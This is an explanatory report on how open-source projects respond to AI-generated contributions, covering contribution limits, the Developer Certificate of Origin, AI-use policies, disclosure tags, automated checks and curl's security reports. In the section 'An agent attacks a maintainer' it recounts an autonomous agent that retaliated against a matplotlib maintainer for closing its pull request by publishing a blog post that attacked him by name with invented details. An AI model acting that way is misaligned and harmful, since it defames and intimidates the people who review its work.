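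Goose therefore asks people to begin with an issue. Maintainers either close it with an explanation or accept it, and contributors then help to work out the design and how to verify the result. People and agents write the code only after the issue is marked "Ready", and the project closes pull requests that don't implement a ready issue. The maintainers also want to give co-author credit to people who report an issue, reproduce it or help to design a solution. This would give people who want a public record a reason to contribute in ways other than sending patches.

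Under the policy in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), contributors to the Godot game engine who have three or fewer merged pull requests need a maintainer's permission before they add features or substantially reorganise code. They can still fix bugs and improve documentation without asking. This lets beginners contribute while protecting reviewers from the submissions that take longest to judge.

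Prior agreement also takes up maintainers' time, because somebody has to run the discussions, and agents can write issues too. Taylor Otwell, the creator of the web framework Laravel, took the opposite approach to goose. He disabled issues on most of Laravel's smaller packages, though not on the main framework, and asked users to have a coding agent open a pull request instead. *Taylor disabled GitHub Issues on most Laravel open-source packages* (Barnes, 2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't mind if the code is poor, because it still documents the problem.

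Another maintainer, brendt_gd (2026), sympathises in *No more issues* but finds that AI-generated pull requests take much more reviewing when nobody has thought about possible solutions first. He also points out that a widespread bug could bring dozens of duplicate fixes, and each might trigger a full round of automated tests. Otwell's rule probably suits small packages, where a maintainer can see at once what a patch is for. In a larger program, a bad patch can hide the problem it was supposed to document.

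### Closing the door

Some projects have stopped taking code from outsiders. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close outsiders' pull requests. Many were formally correct, but their authors had misunderstood the program and rarely returned to discuss the changes. Ruiz asked why he would want other people to write the code when writing it had become the easy part. He said the policy was temporary and would last until GitHub offered better controls. A company pays tldraw's developers, so tldraw depends less on outsiders than a volunteer project does.

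The web framework Symfony is trying the same idea on one new repository, a set of tools for code editors. Symfony's *Experimenting with issue first open source contributions* explains that the repository accepts issues, including those prepared with an agent, but not pull requests. Users know the exact setup in which something failed, which a maintainer can't guess, and the maintainer's agent can test a fix against applications that outsiders can't see. For a young project, writing a new fix from a good issue can be quicker than reworking somebody's patch. Symfony's main repository still welcomes pull requests.

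Refusing all outside contributions protects reviewers completely from unwanted patches. The database SQLite, among the most widely used programs in the world, has long described itself as open source but not open to contributions. But SQLite has a small, stable team that doesn't recruit through pull requests. If a project that does recruit that way stopped accepting them, it would have to find its next maintainers among people whose code it had never seen.

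### Hard cases

A skilled engineer who opened a GitHub account last week to fix a crash at her company would fare differently under each policy. A submission limit would suit her best because she could submit the fix at once, although it wouldn't guarantee that anyone would read it. Vouch would close her pull request until a volunteer answered her request. Lamb would rank her near the top if he believed she used the software, but near the bottom if he went by her account. Godot would let her fix the bug without permission. Goose would require her to discuss it first, which would delay her but let her show what she knows.

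Age rules, by contrast, favour an agent that uses an old account. The long-dormant account that sent Neil Alexander spelling corrections would pass nearly any age test. GitHub exempts an account that meets either the age rule or the merged-pull-request rule, so adding the second rule to the first doesn't stop old accounts. A project would do better to use the merged-pull-request rule alone, although an agent can meet it with a few easy fixes. Vouch ignores an account's age, but it relies on a maintainer to recognise a request that no person thought about. Requiring prior agreement works best, because the maintainer judges the proposal itself, and a sound proposal is worth having whoever owns the account.

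Trusted people can also become careless. A contributor who earned trust with work she wrote herself may start sending an agent's output without reading it, and Vouch will keep letting her in until somebody removes her, since entries in its file don't expire. Maintainers may be slow to notice because they trust her. A cap still limits her unless she is on the bypass list or has write access. The maintainers of GRASS, a mapping program, have so far left their bypass list empty. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, reasons that this protects the project if someone hijacks a close collaborator's account. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that people with write access are the greater danger. The malicious releases of xz and of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages, came from developers'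 accounts that were already trusted. Chiang concludes that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions, while trust depends on having enough reviewers and managing permissions carefully.

Mistakes on a shared list of denounced people can do the most damage to an individual. Suppose 20 projects each wrongly denounce one beginner a year. If they keep separate lists, there are 20 unfair exclusions. If each project blocks everyone on all the lists, there are 400, because all 20 beginners lose access to all 20 projects. Vouch's file allows a reason but doesn't require one, so a maintainer of another project may be unable to tell a proven spammer from someone who merely annoyed a volunteer. A spammer can abandon an account, but an honest beginner may want to keep hers because it's tied to her other work. Projects could limit the harm by sharing only the names they vouch for, or by treating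 another project's denouncement as a reason to look more closely at the person's contributions.

### Optional and reversible

The best defence of these controls is that no project has to use them. Hashimoto left the criteria and the consequences to each project, writing "I'm not the value police for the world." A maintainer can reverse GitHub's limits in a minute. Symfony promises to reopen pull requests if its experiment fails. It plans to look at the quality of issues, how long they take to turn into fixes, the experience of people who report problems, and what the project loses without outside patches. Few projects have set out so clearly how they would judge their own rule. Anyone a project turns away can still fork the code and use their own fix, because open-source licences allow it.

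This is a good argument for letting maintainers experiment, especially when the alternative is that they quit. It is weaker when many projects adopt the same rule. A newcomer turned away by one project can try another, but if most popular projects require a track record, she has few places left to build one. Projects without limits may also receive the submissions that others refuse, which puts pressure on them to add limits too. A maintainer can reverse a setting quickly but can't easily bring back people who gave up while it was on.

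## What do written contribution standards achieve?

Trust lists and submission limits determine whose work a maintainer reads. A written standard can make a named person responsible for a change, save maintainers from explaining the same thing to every newcomer, give them grounds to refuse a contribution, and tell contributors which contributions are welcome.

What written standards achieve depends on contributors' honesty to different degrees. Instructions for running the tests save maintainers some explaining even if half of the contributors ignore them, but a rule about where code may come from assigns responsibility correctly only if the people who sign it tell the truth.

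### The Developer Certificate of Origin

In March 2003 the SCO Group, which sold versions of the Unix operating system, sued IBM for at least a billion dollars, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. SCO also demanded licence fees from companies that used Linux. Courts eventually found that Novell owned the Unix copyrights. In the meantime, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had to work out where old code had come from, partly by searching mailing-list archives that went back to 1992.

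Linus Torvalds responded in May 2004 with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). A contributor accepts it by adding a line to her patch that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives her name and email address. She thereby certifies one of three things:

- She wrote the change, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- She based it on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence.
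- Somebody who had already certified it passed it to her, and she has not altered it.

The contributor also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another line, so the finished commit records the patch's route from the author into the official kernel.

If a company later complains that Linux contains its code, the developers know whom to ask and which of that person's other commits to check. But the Developer Certificate of Origin can't establish that the signer told the truth. She may have copied the code, or her employer may own it without her realising. She may not even have read the certificate, since Git, the standard version-control program, will add the sign-off line if she types two extra characters. Signing also doesn't certify that the code works.

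### A university deceives the kernel's reviewers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel developers a handful of patches that looked like minor repairs, most of which would have introduced flaws. They wanted to show that an attacker could do this unnoticed. They submitted the patches under invented names, so the sign-offs were false. Maintainers rejected or ignored the faulty patches, and none entered the kernel.

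The experiment caused an uproar in April 2021, when a student from the same research group sent more patches, which maintainers considered useless. The student said the patches came from a new analysis tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the kernel's stable releases, suspected another experiment. He refused all further contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

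Volunteers then re-examined 435 commits from the university and found that the great majority were correct but 39 needed fixing. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, asked the university to have an experienced developer check any further patches before submitting them. The kernel's documentation now also includes guidelines that require researchers to get explicit agreement from developers before experimenting on them.

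The DCO did nothing to stop the deception. Review stopped the bad patches, helped by some luck, since a maintainer who ignores a patch hasn't detected anything wrong with it. The researchers had recommended that projects ask contributors to promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, but someone who signs with a false name would presumably make that promise too.

The written rules were more useful afterwards. The researchers had clearly broken the requirement to sign with a real identity, so Kroah-Hartman could act without first arguing about whether the experiment was harmful. Public records also let volunteers find every commit from a university address, although the deceptive patches had come from other addresses. The penalty therefore fell on everyone at the university, including people who had sent good work under their own names. It succeeded because the university cared about its reputation,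 so it would not have worked against an anonymous attacker with nothing to lose.

### What 281 AI policies require

Projects have recently written many standards about AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found rules on AI for contributors in 245 of them. It added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, and classified all 281 by hand.

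| Subject | What the policy says | Number of policies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Permits AI | 214 | 76.2% |
| | Encourages AI | 20 | 7.1% |
| | Forbids AI | 42 | 14.9% |
| Comments and discussion | Permits or encourages AI | 41 | 14.6% |
| | Forbids AI | 78 | 27.8% |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | Permits or encourages AI | 47 | 16.7% |
| | Forbids AI | 41 | 14.6% |
| Human involvement | Demands a high level | 189 | 67.3% |
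| Disclosure of AI use | Requires it | 137 | 48.8% |
| | Says it is unnecessary | 13 | 4.6% |
| Accountability | Assigns it to the contributor | 122 | 43.4% |

Altogether, 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI-assisted code. A "high level" of human involvement means that somebody must, for example, review, understand or test the work. Only three policies allow full automation.

Many projects that accept AI-written code don't want AI-written comments. Maintainers of the database DuckDB, for instance, may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. This distinction is sensible because maintainers can test code no matter who wrote it, but they ask contributors questions to find out what the contributors themselves know.

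The percentages describe only popular projects that have a policy. The search found no policy in about 88% of the 2,000 repositories, and policies may be even rarer in smaller projects. The figures also do not show that open source is becoming more welcoming to AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) had earlier found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, and the later study treats the rise to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction. However, the difference of five percentage points could come entirely from changes in method. The earlier study counted policies that "discourage" AI, while the later one counted those that "forbid" it, used a larger sample and searched more kinds of file.

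Hora and colleagues also counted the measures that policies threaten or use against AI slop:

| Countermeasure | Number |
|---|---|
| Close pull requests with little or no review | 91 |
| Ban or block users | 39 |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 |
| Label suspect pull requests | 4 |
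| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce users publicly | 3 |

Closing pull requests accounts for 48.4% of the 188 countermeasures but appears in only about a third of the 281 policies. Most of the listed measures warn contributors what will happen to bad work, which saves maintainers from writing a new justification for each refusal. The study can't show how often the measures are applied.

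Maintainers are still revising these texts. In a separate sample of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already changed 51% of the files at least once. The median length of the changed files grew from 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 recorded commits clearly explained their purpose. Of those, eight tightened quality controls, seven concerned disclosure and three restricted the use of AI. A revision can mean that the old rule failed, that maintainers learned something, or that somebody moved the file to a more visible place.

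### Linux drops its disclosure line

The Linux kernel's developers agreed on the outline of an AI policy at their annual summit in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they wanted human accountability and disclosure, and did not welcome purely machine-generated patches. The written policy came out with Linux 7.0 and included a request that contributors add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In the following months, there was a proposal to warn contributors in the kernel's documentation that omitting this line might impede acceptance.

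By July 2026 some developers no longer saw the point of the line identifying the model used for a commit. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for it in *coding-assistants* (2026). Developers could use it to find a model's commits if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to produce a certain kind of security flaw more often. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever be needed.

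Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was sure why the project wanted the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026, *Documentation*). Kroah-Hartman disagreed with the first point, replying: "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Stoakes, 2026, *Documentation*). Another participant in the *Documentation* thread asked how much AI help required a tag, since a person might generate an entire patch in one go or carefully go through everything the model wrote.

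The project first tried a compromise, replacing the model's name with "LLM" (large language model). Corbet noted that at least one maintainer had been deleting the lines before accepting patches, and asked whether the change would be enough to stop this. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. Reviewers would have learned more from that than from a product name.

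At their next summit, in Prague on 8 October, developers decided to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Even Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart still thought clear expectations mattered, even if some people would break them. Torvalds answered that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

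The 10% figure undermines Corbet's reasons for the tag. If AI had actually helped with half of the commits, a search for the tag would find only a fifth of those AI-assisted commits, so developers worried about one model's code would still have to check the untagged ones.

By November the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentioned "Assisted-by". It still forbids AI agents to add a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes an LWN report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. Contributors should now explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can read it when they need it, but it doesn't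 become part of the commit.

In October, Torvalds posted a set of kernel patches after Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests under his direction, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, so the episode supports his view that the choice of tool is little indication of competence. It also shows how much the policy relies on reviewers, who are under strain. One has stepped back from reviewing the kernel's memory-management code because of the time lost to slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

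### LLVM asks for a person who understands the work

LLVM is a set of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. The project had managed without a formal rule against nuisance contributions until their number grew in 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. LLVM now lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model produces before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about it. The rule also covers design proposals, bug reports and comments.

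The proposal *LLVM AI tool policy* justifies the policy on the grounds that processing contributions "is not free". LLVM calls contributions "extractive" if they take more from the project in reviewing time than they give back, an idea it borrows from Nadia Eghbal's book. An early draft, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2025), gave maintainers a standard reply to paste in response to such contributions. They were then to add a label and stop engaging unless the author could justify the contribution. A standard reply lets a tired maintainer refuse work without composing a polite explanation, and makes the refusal less personal.

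The draft defined an extractive contribution as one that somebody had generated with a tool or that "simply requires significant revision". The second criterion is more useful because it lets a maintainer refuse a patch that needs too much work without having to prove that an AI wrote it. That criterion could also discourage beginners whose first patches need a lot of revision, which is presumably why the draft encouraged maintainers to spend time helping newcomers learn.

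LLVM forbids any use of AI tools on tasks labelled "good first issue". These tasks are rarely urgent, and maintainers could often finish them faster than they can explain them, but they leave them open so that newcomers can get to know the code. An AI agent that completes one saves the project little work and leaves newcomers with one fewer task to learn from.

Projects in the Rust programming language have made similar changes. The policy of rust-analyzer, a tool that helps programmers edit Rust code, requires a human who understands the AI's work and bars autonomous agents from opening pull requests or issues. Hora and colleagues report that the Rust compiler team has also given reviewers more power to reject burdensome pull requests outright.

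### Zig bets on contributors

The project behind Zig, another programming language, bans all AI-generated code and prose. The ban covers comments on the bug tracker, including those translated into English by machine. People who don't write English may post in their own language and leave readers to translate.

Loris Cro, who works on community matters for the Zig Software Foundation, defends Zig's ban on AI-written contributions by comparing review to poker, where a good player plays the person, not the cards. Zig's maintainers help newcomers with imperfect first patches in the hope of gaining trusted contributors, but they have nobody to train when AI writes the patch.

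This argument doesn't depend on AI-written code being bad, so it will still hold if models improve. Its weakness is that it assumes nobody who uses AI is learning. An engineer might study the compiler for weeks, design a fix herself and have a model write the code. Zig would reject her patch, although LLVM would accept it. Zig therefore loses some useful work, but a project with more pull requests than it can review may consider that a small loss.

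Other bans exist mainly to limit the work of reviewing. Hora and Robbes report that the Immich photo storage project asks people not to send AI-generated pull requests because they tend to need so much back-and-forth. Better models could weaken that reason within months. A project that has put its reason in writing can more easily notice when the reason no longer applies.

### The copyright argument

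Copyright makes some projects more cautious about AI-generated contributions, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data almost word for word. In June 2025 the QEMU project, which develops a program that lets one computer imitate another, announced that it would decline such contributions. QEMU uses the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), and its developers did not see how anyone could honestly certify the origin of a model's output. The Linux kernel's developers use the same certificate but leave that judgment to the person who signs.

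The kernel's approach is less burdensome, but it requires contributors to certify something they often can't check. A programmer usually knows whether she has copied a function from another project. If a model wrote the function, she may not know that it closely resembles somebody else's code. The project can still use her signature to identify whom to ask, but the signature is weaker evidence of where the code came from.

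Purely AI-generated work can't have copyright in the United States, and the US Copyright Office expects people who register a partly AI-generated work to say which parts are human. The LPAR blog argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux an AI wrote, nobody will be able to enforce Linux's licence, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code.

People wrote most of the kernel long before AI coding tools existed, and they don't lose their copyright when somebody later adds a patch written with AI. Copyright is a bigger concern for new components that a model wrote almost entirely, and for young projects with little older human-written code. Courts have not settled how much human direction is enough for copyright, so a project that keeps records of it now may find them useful later.

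### Can anyone enforce these rules?

A disclosure rule fails when contributors are worse off disclosing than staying quiet. Few of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop had disclosed AI use, and ESLint could not reliably detect the users who didn't disclose it. The kernel is stronger evidence because its contributors mostly want a lasting relationship with the project, yet even there use of the disclosure tag was far from universal.

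Some projects try to remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promises not to penalise contributors who disclose it, but says it will reject pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. This gives contributors more reason to be honest, provided that reviewers treat disclosed AI work fairly. However, someone who wrote her own code could be rejected on suspicion alone.

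Contributors who want to disclose their use of AI face conflicting instructions from different projects. According to Hora and colleagues, Apache Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line as disclosure. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, forbids that line and asks for "Assisted-by" with the name of the model. Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags. Other projects ask for disclosure only when AI use is "significant", a word each contributor has to interpret. Godot, a game engine, is more precise and presumes that changes under 15 lines are trivial. A shared format would clear up much of this confusion, but contributors could still hide their AI use.

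A complete ban is harder to enforce fairly than it looks. Suppose that maintainers recognise 70% of AI-written pull requests and wrongly suspect 10% of those that people wrote themselves. Out of 100 pull requests:

| Written by AI | Written by people | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 42 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 7 | 9 |

If most contributors obey the ban, the project moves towards the second row, where more than half of the accusations are false. Maintainers therefore need to accuse people more cautiously as compliance rises. They could ask a suspected contributor to explain her design, which gives an honest person a chance to clear her name, but the suspect might paste the question into a chatbot.

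A ban on AI-generated work can be worthwhile even if maintainers can't reliably detect such work. Many people will respect a clear request, and those who don't have little reason to complain when a maintainer rejects their contribution. Zig's ban probably keeps out a good deal of AI-generated work this way.

Standards are easier to enforce when they concern something a reviewer can see. She can tell whether a patch includes a test, addresses an accepted issue or stays within the requested scope, and she can judge whether reviewing it is worth her time. One project in the study by Hora and colleagues said it had revised its policy to "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". The reviewer still has to judge the evidence, but she doesn't have to guess how someone wrote the code.

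### An agent attacks a maintainer

Rules that assign responsibility to a contributor depend on having a person to hold responsible. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that proposed a small change to make the library faster. It came from an account called MJ Rathbun, which an AI agent was running through OpenClaw, a program that lets agents work for long periods without supervision. Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code, and its maintainers had set this change aside for newcomers.

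The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh writes that the agent had gone through his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. In the post, the agent claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his territory, and it presented invented details as facts. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh initially had no way to find out who was responsible. The operator later contacted him anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had acted on its own, but an outsider can't rule out that a person ordered the attack.

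Matplotlib's written rule let Shambaugh refuse the pull request quickly without judging the code's quality, because even an excellent change would have used up a task meant for learning. The rule gave him no protection afterwards, because he could not identify anyone accountable for the agent's behaviour. The operator would have lost very little if the account had been banned, and an entry on a public list of denounced users, such as Ghostty's, has the same weakness.

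Shambaugh could defend himself publicly and had many sympathetic readers, but he worried that a similar attack could work against someone else, especially if an agent found or invented something more damaging. A maintainer who expects a personal attack may hesitate to enforce the rules, and a better-written policy would not remove that fear.

Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". Only 26 of the countermeasures they counted, about 9% of the policies, explicitly ban such agents. More policies require a human who understands the work, which excludes most unsupervised agents in practice, so the conclusion is reasonable if "forbidden" includes these indirect bans.

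### Rules for agents to read

Some policies address agents directly. The llama.cpp policy, for a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, tells any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This may work well because agents often read a project's instructions before starting, whereas many people skip them. But an agent may not find the policy, or its operator may have told it to continue regardless.

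According to the kernel's documentation, an AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the result. It must state plainly what it could not build or test, and it must never send anything itself. A person reviews the finished work and decides whether to submit it. These instructions reduce how much has to be explained to people and agents, and they shift some of the checking from maintainers to contributors and their assistants.

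*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further with an "Agent Governance Manifest", a file of project rules that software can read. It would divide the code into areas by risk and specify the evidence required for changes to each. A project could, for instance, mark its encryption code as high-risk and require test results before review. The contributor's agent would prepare the evidence and the contributor would confirm it. The maintainer would see immediately what was missing and would still decide whether to merge.

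Gao and colleagues examined 50 GitHub repositories and found scattered rules on AI, but no project that had combined them into such a system. They then asked 15 people to review contributions with and without material based on the manifest. Participants identified the exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with the material and 15 of 37 without it. They rated the support they received 6.14 out of 7 with the material and 3.27 without it. In a separate trial, 15 contributors completed 45 tasks with the help of agents, and 41 of the resulting packages passed a strict structural check.

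The trials were small, and they mostly tested whether people could recover information that the manifest was designed to supply. They did not show that reviewers accepted better code or spent less time on bad submissions. An agent can also produce perfectly formatted evidence for a useless change. Maintainers would benefit most where a program could rerun the tests and confirm the results without relying on what the contributor wrote in the form.

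## What can automated checks catch, and what do they miss?

An automated check can test a pull request at any hour, and it applies the same rules to a stranger as to the project's founder. Programmers call it a quality gate if a submission must pass it to go any further. Gates suit an overloaded project because computers do most of the work. But a gate can only test what somebody has managed to turn into a program, and that rarely includes whether the project needs a particular feature.

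### From formatting to merging

Large projects usually run several gates, with the quickest first, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't use up an hour of computing.

| Gate | What the program does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Compares the layout with the project's style rules | Untidy code | Tidy nonsense |
| Build | Turns the source code into a working program | A call to a function that doesn't exist | A program that runs but gives wrong answers |
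| Tests | Runs the code on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | Damage to an existing feature | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Security scan | Searches for leaked passwords, components with known flaws and risky patterns | A password left in a file | A mistake in the design |
| Merge queue | Tests the change together with everything merged since its author began | Two changes that clash | Whatever the tests miss |

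The first four gates run when a contributor opens or updates a pull request. She sees any failures and can fix them without taking up anyone else's time. The merge queue runs last, after a maintainer has approved the change.

### Two good changes that fail together

Graydon Hoare, who created the Rust programming language, was on a team that built an early system of this kind in about 2001. *Repos that always pass their tests* (2022) quotes the principle he drew from it in a 2014 blog post: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". Hoare named it the Not Rocket Science Rule because a colleague had described the idea as "not rocket science". In the post, which *Not Rocket Science Rule* reproduces, he calls the system "Unforgiving, but fair". Programmers could write whatever they liked in their own copies, but the system rejected any change that broke a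 test.

Testing each pull request on its own is not enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose five parts of a program use a function called `send_mail`.

1. Iris renames the function `send_message` and updates all five places. Her pull request passes every test.
2. On the same day Tom adds a password-reset page that calls `send_mail`. His pull request also passes, because the old name still exists in his copy.
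3. A maintainer merges both. Git combines them without complaint, since Iris and Tom edited different lines.
4. The program no longer builds, because Tom's page calls a function that has gone.

Two pull requests can work separately but fail when combined, even if neither contributor made a mistake. A reviewer could read both carefully without noticing the problem. Checks therefore need to test the code as it will exist after the merge. Jane Street's *making never break the build scale*, a post on the trading firm's technology blog, describes a bot that combines each pull request with the latest code and tests the result. A merge queue does the same for a line of approved changes.

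Testing them one by one can be slow. If the tests take 30 minutes, a project can merge at most 48 changes a day. A queue can instead test eight changes as a batch. If each has a 2% chance of breaking something, the whole batch passes with probability

0.98⁸ ≈ 85%,

and one test run replaces eight. When a batch fails, the queue splits it to find the culprit.

*Of Rats and Ratchets* (2024) recommends using Hoare's rule as a ratchet. Whenever developers fix a problem, they also add a check that fails if the problem returns. Maintainers who do this can write one check for a mistake instead of explaining it to every newcomer who makes it.

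### Evidence from 246 projects

*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, 2015) studied 246 projects that had adopted Travis CI, then a popular testing service. It compared each project's monthly figures for the year before adoption with those for the year after. The statistical model controlled for team size, project age and popularity, and the amount of code and tests.

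| Monthly outcome | Change associated with continuous integration |
|---|---|
| Team members' pull requests merged | +21% |
| Team members' pull requests rejected | −30% |
| Outsiders' pull requests merged | No clear change |
| Outsiders' pull requests rejected | −21% |
| Bugs reported by team members | +48% |
| Bugs reported by users | No clear change |

The paper reports larger falls in rejections (42.3% for team members and 26% for outsiders), but these figures don't follow from its model. In this kind of model, a coefficient *b* means a change of *e*ᵇ − 1. For team members, *b* is −0.353, which gives a fall of 30%. Using 0.353 instead gives 42.3%, so the minus sign was probably left out of the calculation.

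Vasilescu and colleagues suggest that outsiders had fewer contributions rejected because they could see a failed test and fix their work before a maintainer judged it. That is plausible, and it is what a project would want from an automated check. Their summary also says that teams could accept more outside contributions, but the evidence for this is weak because the estimated rise of about 9% was small enough to be due to chance.

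The study did not find a decline in quality, but it could easily have missed one. Only 42 of the projects labelled their bug reports consistently enough to be counted. The estimated change in bugs reported by users was a rise of 18%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 76%.

Projects also chose when to adopt the service. A team might do so because interest was growing or because it had just become more serious about quality, and either could change the figures even if the tests had no effect. Vasilescu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study preliminary.

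Some projects run a continuous integration service but pay little attention to writing tests or building often. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) discusses earlier research on this pattern, known as "Continuous Integration Theater". In such projects, a pull request can pass the automated checks even when its code is faulty.

### How curl tests pull requests

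curl, the data-transfer project that ended its bug bounty in January 2026, has unusually thorough checks for contributions. According to its guide to these checks, every pull request must build without warnings on Linux, macOS, Windows and the BSD systems, follow basic style rules, pass the whole test suite and work with several encryption libraries. The contributor must fix any failure.

*curl CI performance and reliability*, a developer's account from about the start of 2025, reports roughly 170 separate CI jobs per pull request, up from about 130 two months earlier. In a 2022 discussion on the curl-library mailing list, one developer wrote that waiting two or three hours for results was not usually a problem, because the jobs mostly finished before anyone had a chance to review the change. When a maintainer starts reviewing a pull request, she can normally see whether it works on systems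 she doesn't own.

So many jobs have to be very reliable. If each of 170 jobs failed by mistake once in 1,000 runs, the share of perfectly good pull requests with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 16%.

At one mistake in 100 runs, it would be 82%. People who see that many false alarms learn to ignore the results, so the gate no longer protects anyone.

In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg says he wants each change to pass the tests and satisfy a human reviewer before he merges it, but he doesn't care whether an AI wrote it.

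Curl's 170 automated jobs have not kept its pull request queue under control. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reports that pull requests made with AI rose steeply over about a month. Their quality was uneven, and many people pasted in long generated explanations, some probably because they didn't understand their own change. Curl responded by cutting the limit on open pull requests to two per contributor.

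### Why security reports had no gate

Curl had no comparable automated checks for reports of security flaws, which got priority for human attention. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom typically answered within an hour. Several then assessed the report, sometimes for days. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still commits the team to confirming that a human has seen the report.

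Automated checks can run the code in a pull request, but a security report is mainly an argument about code that already exists. Running curl's tests again won't show whether the report is correct, because released code with a real vulnerability has normally passed them already. The work of reviewing reports is also harder to share. Anyone can help review a public pull request, but a project wants as few people as possible to know about a serious flaw before it is fixed.

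Curl could have required each vulnerability report to include a working demonstration and had a computer run it, which might have stopped much of the slop that arrived in 2025. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, dissects a report that could not have passed such a check, because it named a function curl doesn't have and described a crash that never happened.

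The same gate would do little about the accurate reports that overwhelmed curl in 2026. The 45 findings that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November came with code to reproduce them, as Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The hard question is usually whether the behaviour could hurt anyone. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models find bizarre combinations of curl's options that do something unexpected but that no real application is likely to use. A computer can confirm the unexpected behaviour, but someone who knows how people use curl has to judge whether it matters.

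A strict automated check could also do serious harm by wrongly rejecting a report of a severe flaw because the demonstration needs an unusual computer. Billions of devices may then remain open to attack. A wrongly rejected pull request does less harm because the contributor can correct it and try again.

### ClueBot NG and the price of false alarms

Wikipedia faces a similar difficulty, since nobody can run a test suite on a sentence. It publishes most edits immediately, and people and programs remove the bad ones afterwards. On the English edition a bot called ClueBot NG has removed vandalism since 2010. In outline, it works like this:

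1. Volunteers classify a large collection of past edits as vandalism or not.
2. A learning program works out which features, such as particular words or the deletion of a whole page, tend to go with vandalism.
3. The bot uses these patterns to give every new edit a score. The higher the score, the more the edit resembles vandalism.
4. The operators decide what share of good edits they are willing to remove by mistake. They use the classified edits to find the score that keeps mistakes below that share, and the bot reverts (undoes) anything that scores higher.

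The choice in the last step matters most. Suppose 60 of 1,000 edits are vandalism and 940 are good. The rates below are invented, but any bot of this kind faces a similar trade-off.

| Good edits the operators will sacrifice | Vandalism caught | Vandal edits removed | Good edits removed | Vandal edits left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 24 | about 1 | 36 |
| 1% | 70% | 42 | about 9 | 18 |
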